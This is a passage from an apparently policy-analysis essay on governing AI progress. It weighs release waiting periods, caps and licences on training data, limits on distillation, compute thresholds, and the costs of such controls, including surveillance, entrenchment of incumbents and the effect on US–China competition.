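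Waiting periods seem to slow capability growth more. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) added them to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait applies again to each new AI model. It is still modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued for slowing down by a year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed waiting periods would not achieve that.

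Outsiders also can't check a voluntary delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date and that Anthropic decides when it has done enough. Its author still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk.

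OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Reece 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). This would cap a model's capability rather than the speed at which it improves, and would require the same capability tests as the SAFE AI Act.

### The same rules written for data

Each rule on compute has a counterpart for data, though few have a sponsor.

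| Rule | Who has proposed something similar | What enforcement needs | How developers could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on dataset size | No government, as far as is known | Access to the full dataset and a way to count duplicates | Repeat the data, choose better data, enlarge the model |
| Licences for training data | Hausenloy and colleagues for vendors' customers, Bloomfield and colleagues for pathogen data | Vendors and archives that check each buyer | Use public archives, hire experts directly |
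| Limit on synthetic data | No government, as far as is known | Records of what a developer's models generated and trained on | Download synthetic data that others have released |
| Limit on distillation | Anthropic, IAPS | Account records from model companies, and penalties | Switch to another teacher, buy saved conversations |

The best argument for a cap on dataset size is that datasets have grown along with compute, and the scaling law implies that enlarging the model alone brings diminishing returns. But the cap would have to be very low, because developers can train on the same text more than once. If a government froze datasets at 5.8 trillion tokens, the size used for the 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example, a developer could go over the text four times and train almost as if it had 23 trillion tokens. That would be enough for a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter.

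The government could count repeated tokens too. An inspector could check the total from the developer's compute records and the size of the model, without reading the data. By the refitted Chinchilla law, a developer under this cap with ten times the compute would build a larger model and reduce its loss above the irreducible minimum from 0.095 to 0.067. With no cap on data, it would reach 0.063. The cap would therefore slow the developer very little until its compute grew much further, and it would push developers towards better data, which may already be the main source of efficiency gains.

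Licences would work best for data that nobody has collected yet. A government could require them for expert-written tasks, practice environments for reinforcement learning and new laboratory measurements, and bar vendors from selling to buyers without one. It could also set a quota for each developer, as it might for chips. A single permit system for all training text would be far harder to enforce because so much of it is already in public archives. Current bills would mainly require disclosure. For example, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would require transparency about how developers build and train models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency*, 2026).

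A general limit on synthetic data would fail because an inspector usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a passage. A narrower rule might work. Evaluators inside a company could forbid reinforcement learning on tasks taken from AI research, since they could read the list of tasks and see the chips in use. Such a rule would still hold back only one route to automated research, because models can learn many of the same skills from general programming practice.

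Limits on distillation have the most support, but they protect a lead without slowing the leader, so they affect overall growth indirectly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. Besides distillation, developers can follow by copying proven methods, buying the same specialised datasets and stealing secrets.

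### What control would cost

The biggest drawback of slowing AI is losing the good it would have done. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, mention new cures and abundant robotic labour. They favour preparing now for a slowdown, with measures that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that existing models could support years of growth even if frontier development stopped, as long as companies kept building data centres. That would reduce the loss, but patients would still have to wait for drugs that only a better model could find.

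Surveillance is a serious drawback of a strict compute cap. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse powers to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. But they argue that without an agreement, superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This may convince someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that it is coming soon would be accepting definite intrusions to avoid a danger they consider remote.

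Rules on data would intrude in other ways. Inspectors enforcing a dataset cap would have to read private archives and company records, and might have to search people's drives for hidden copies. Inspectors checking compute can learn a good deal from a building's power supply without opening a file.

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would hardly affect small developers, but the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would affect university laboratories and start-ups that could never train a frontier model. They would have to move their work to monitored facilities and might need approval for runs that are now routine. Scher and colleagues would exempt safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars, but someone would have to decide which uses qualified.

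A hard cap could also entrench the companies that trained large models before it took effect. They could keep selling those models, while no newcomer could legally train one as large. Data licences also favour large companies, which can afford to pay for them. The US government raised this as one of its objections to compulsory copyright licences. A cap on dataset size might lead developers to drop text in less widely spoken languages first. Stricter distillation rules would hinder small companies and academics, who often use a larger model's answers to train a cheaper one.

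These rules could also slow only American developers. ChinaTalk expects a limit on their compute to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute, so losing a large share of it sets a developer back less than one might think. Chinese developers would also have weaker American models to learn from. Lifland argues that the time gained would be too short, because reducing AI risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown.

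### Rules for each aim

To slow all developers, governments would need a compute cap that tightens as efficiency improves, limits on the use of AI in AI research, and eventually an agreement between the United States and China. The United States could start alone by rationing research compute and placing auditors inside companies. It could keep this up for perhaps a year before China caught up, or longer if export controls and defences against distillation kept working. Capability tests would add more to these measures than a cap on data, which would add little, because the tests could show whether developers were getting around the compute rules.

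The United States is already assembling the useful combination of rules for slowing one country. Amodei's version includes controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on remote access to data centres, protection for model weights and research secrets, and a crackdown on distillation, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He would add domestic regulation, which serves a different purpose but need not conflict with the rest. Licences for expert data could strengthen the package with fairly little added burden, since vendors already know their customers.

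Blocking a single dangerous capability calls first for data rules that filter the training data of open models and set graded access to new pathogen data. A compute threshold can help only to identify which biological models regulators should examine, and it would have to be far below 10²⁴ FLOP. For skills such as hacking, controlling who may use the model is a better choice than controlling data or compute.

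A government can set a much lower compute threshold for reporting training runs than for banning them. Notifying a regulator of a 10²⁴ FLOP run would take a developer little time, and the regulator could lower the threshold every year without outlawing any models. Cloud records would help the regulator find undeclared runs. The developer would then have to show its dataset to an evaluator and report the compute it used for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic data.
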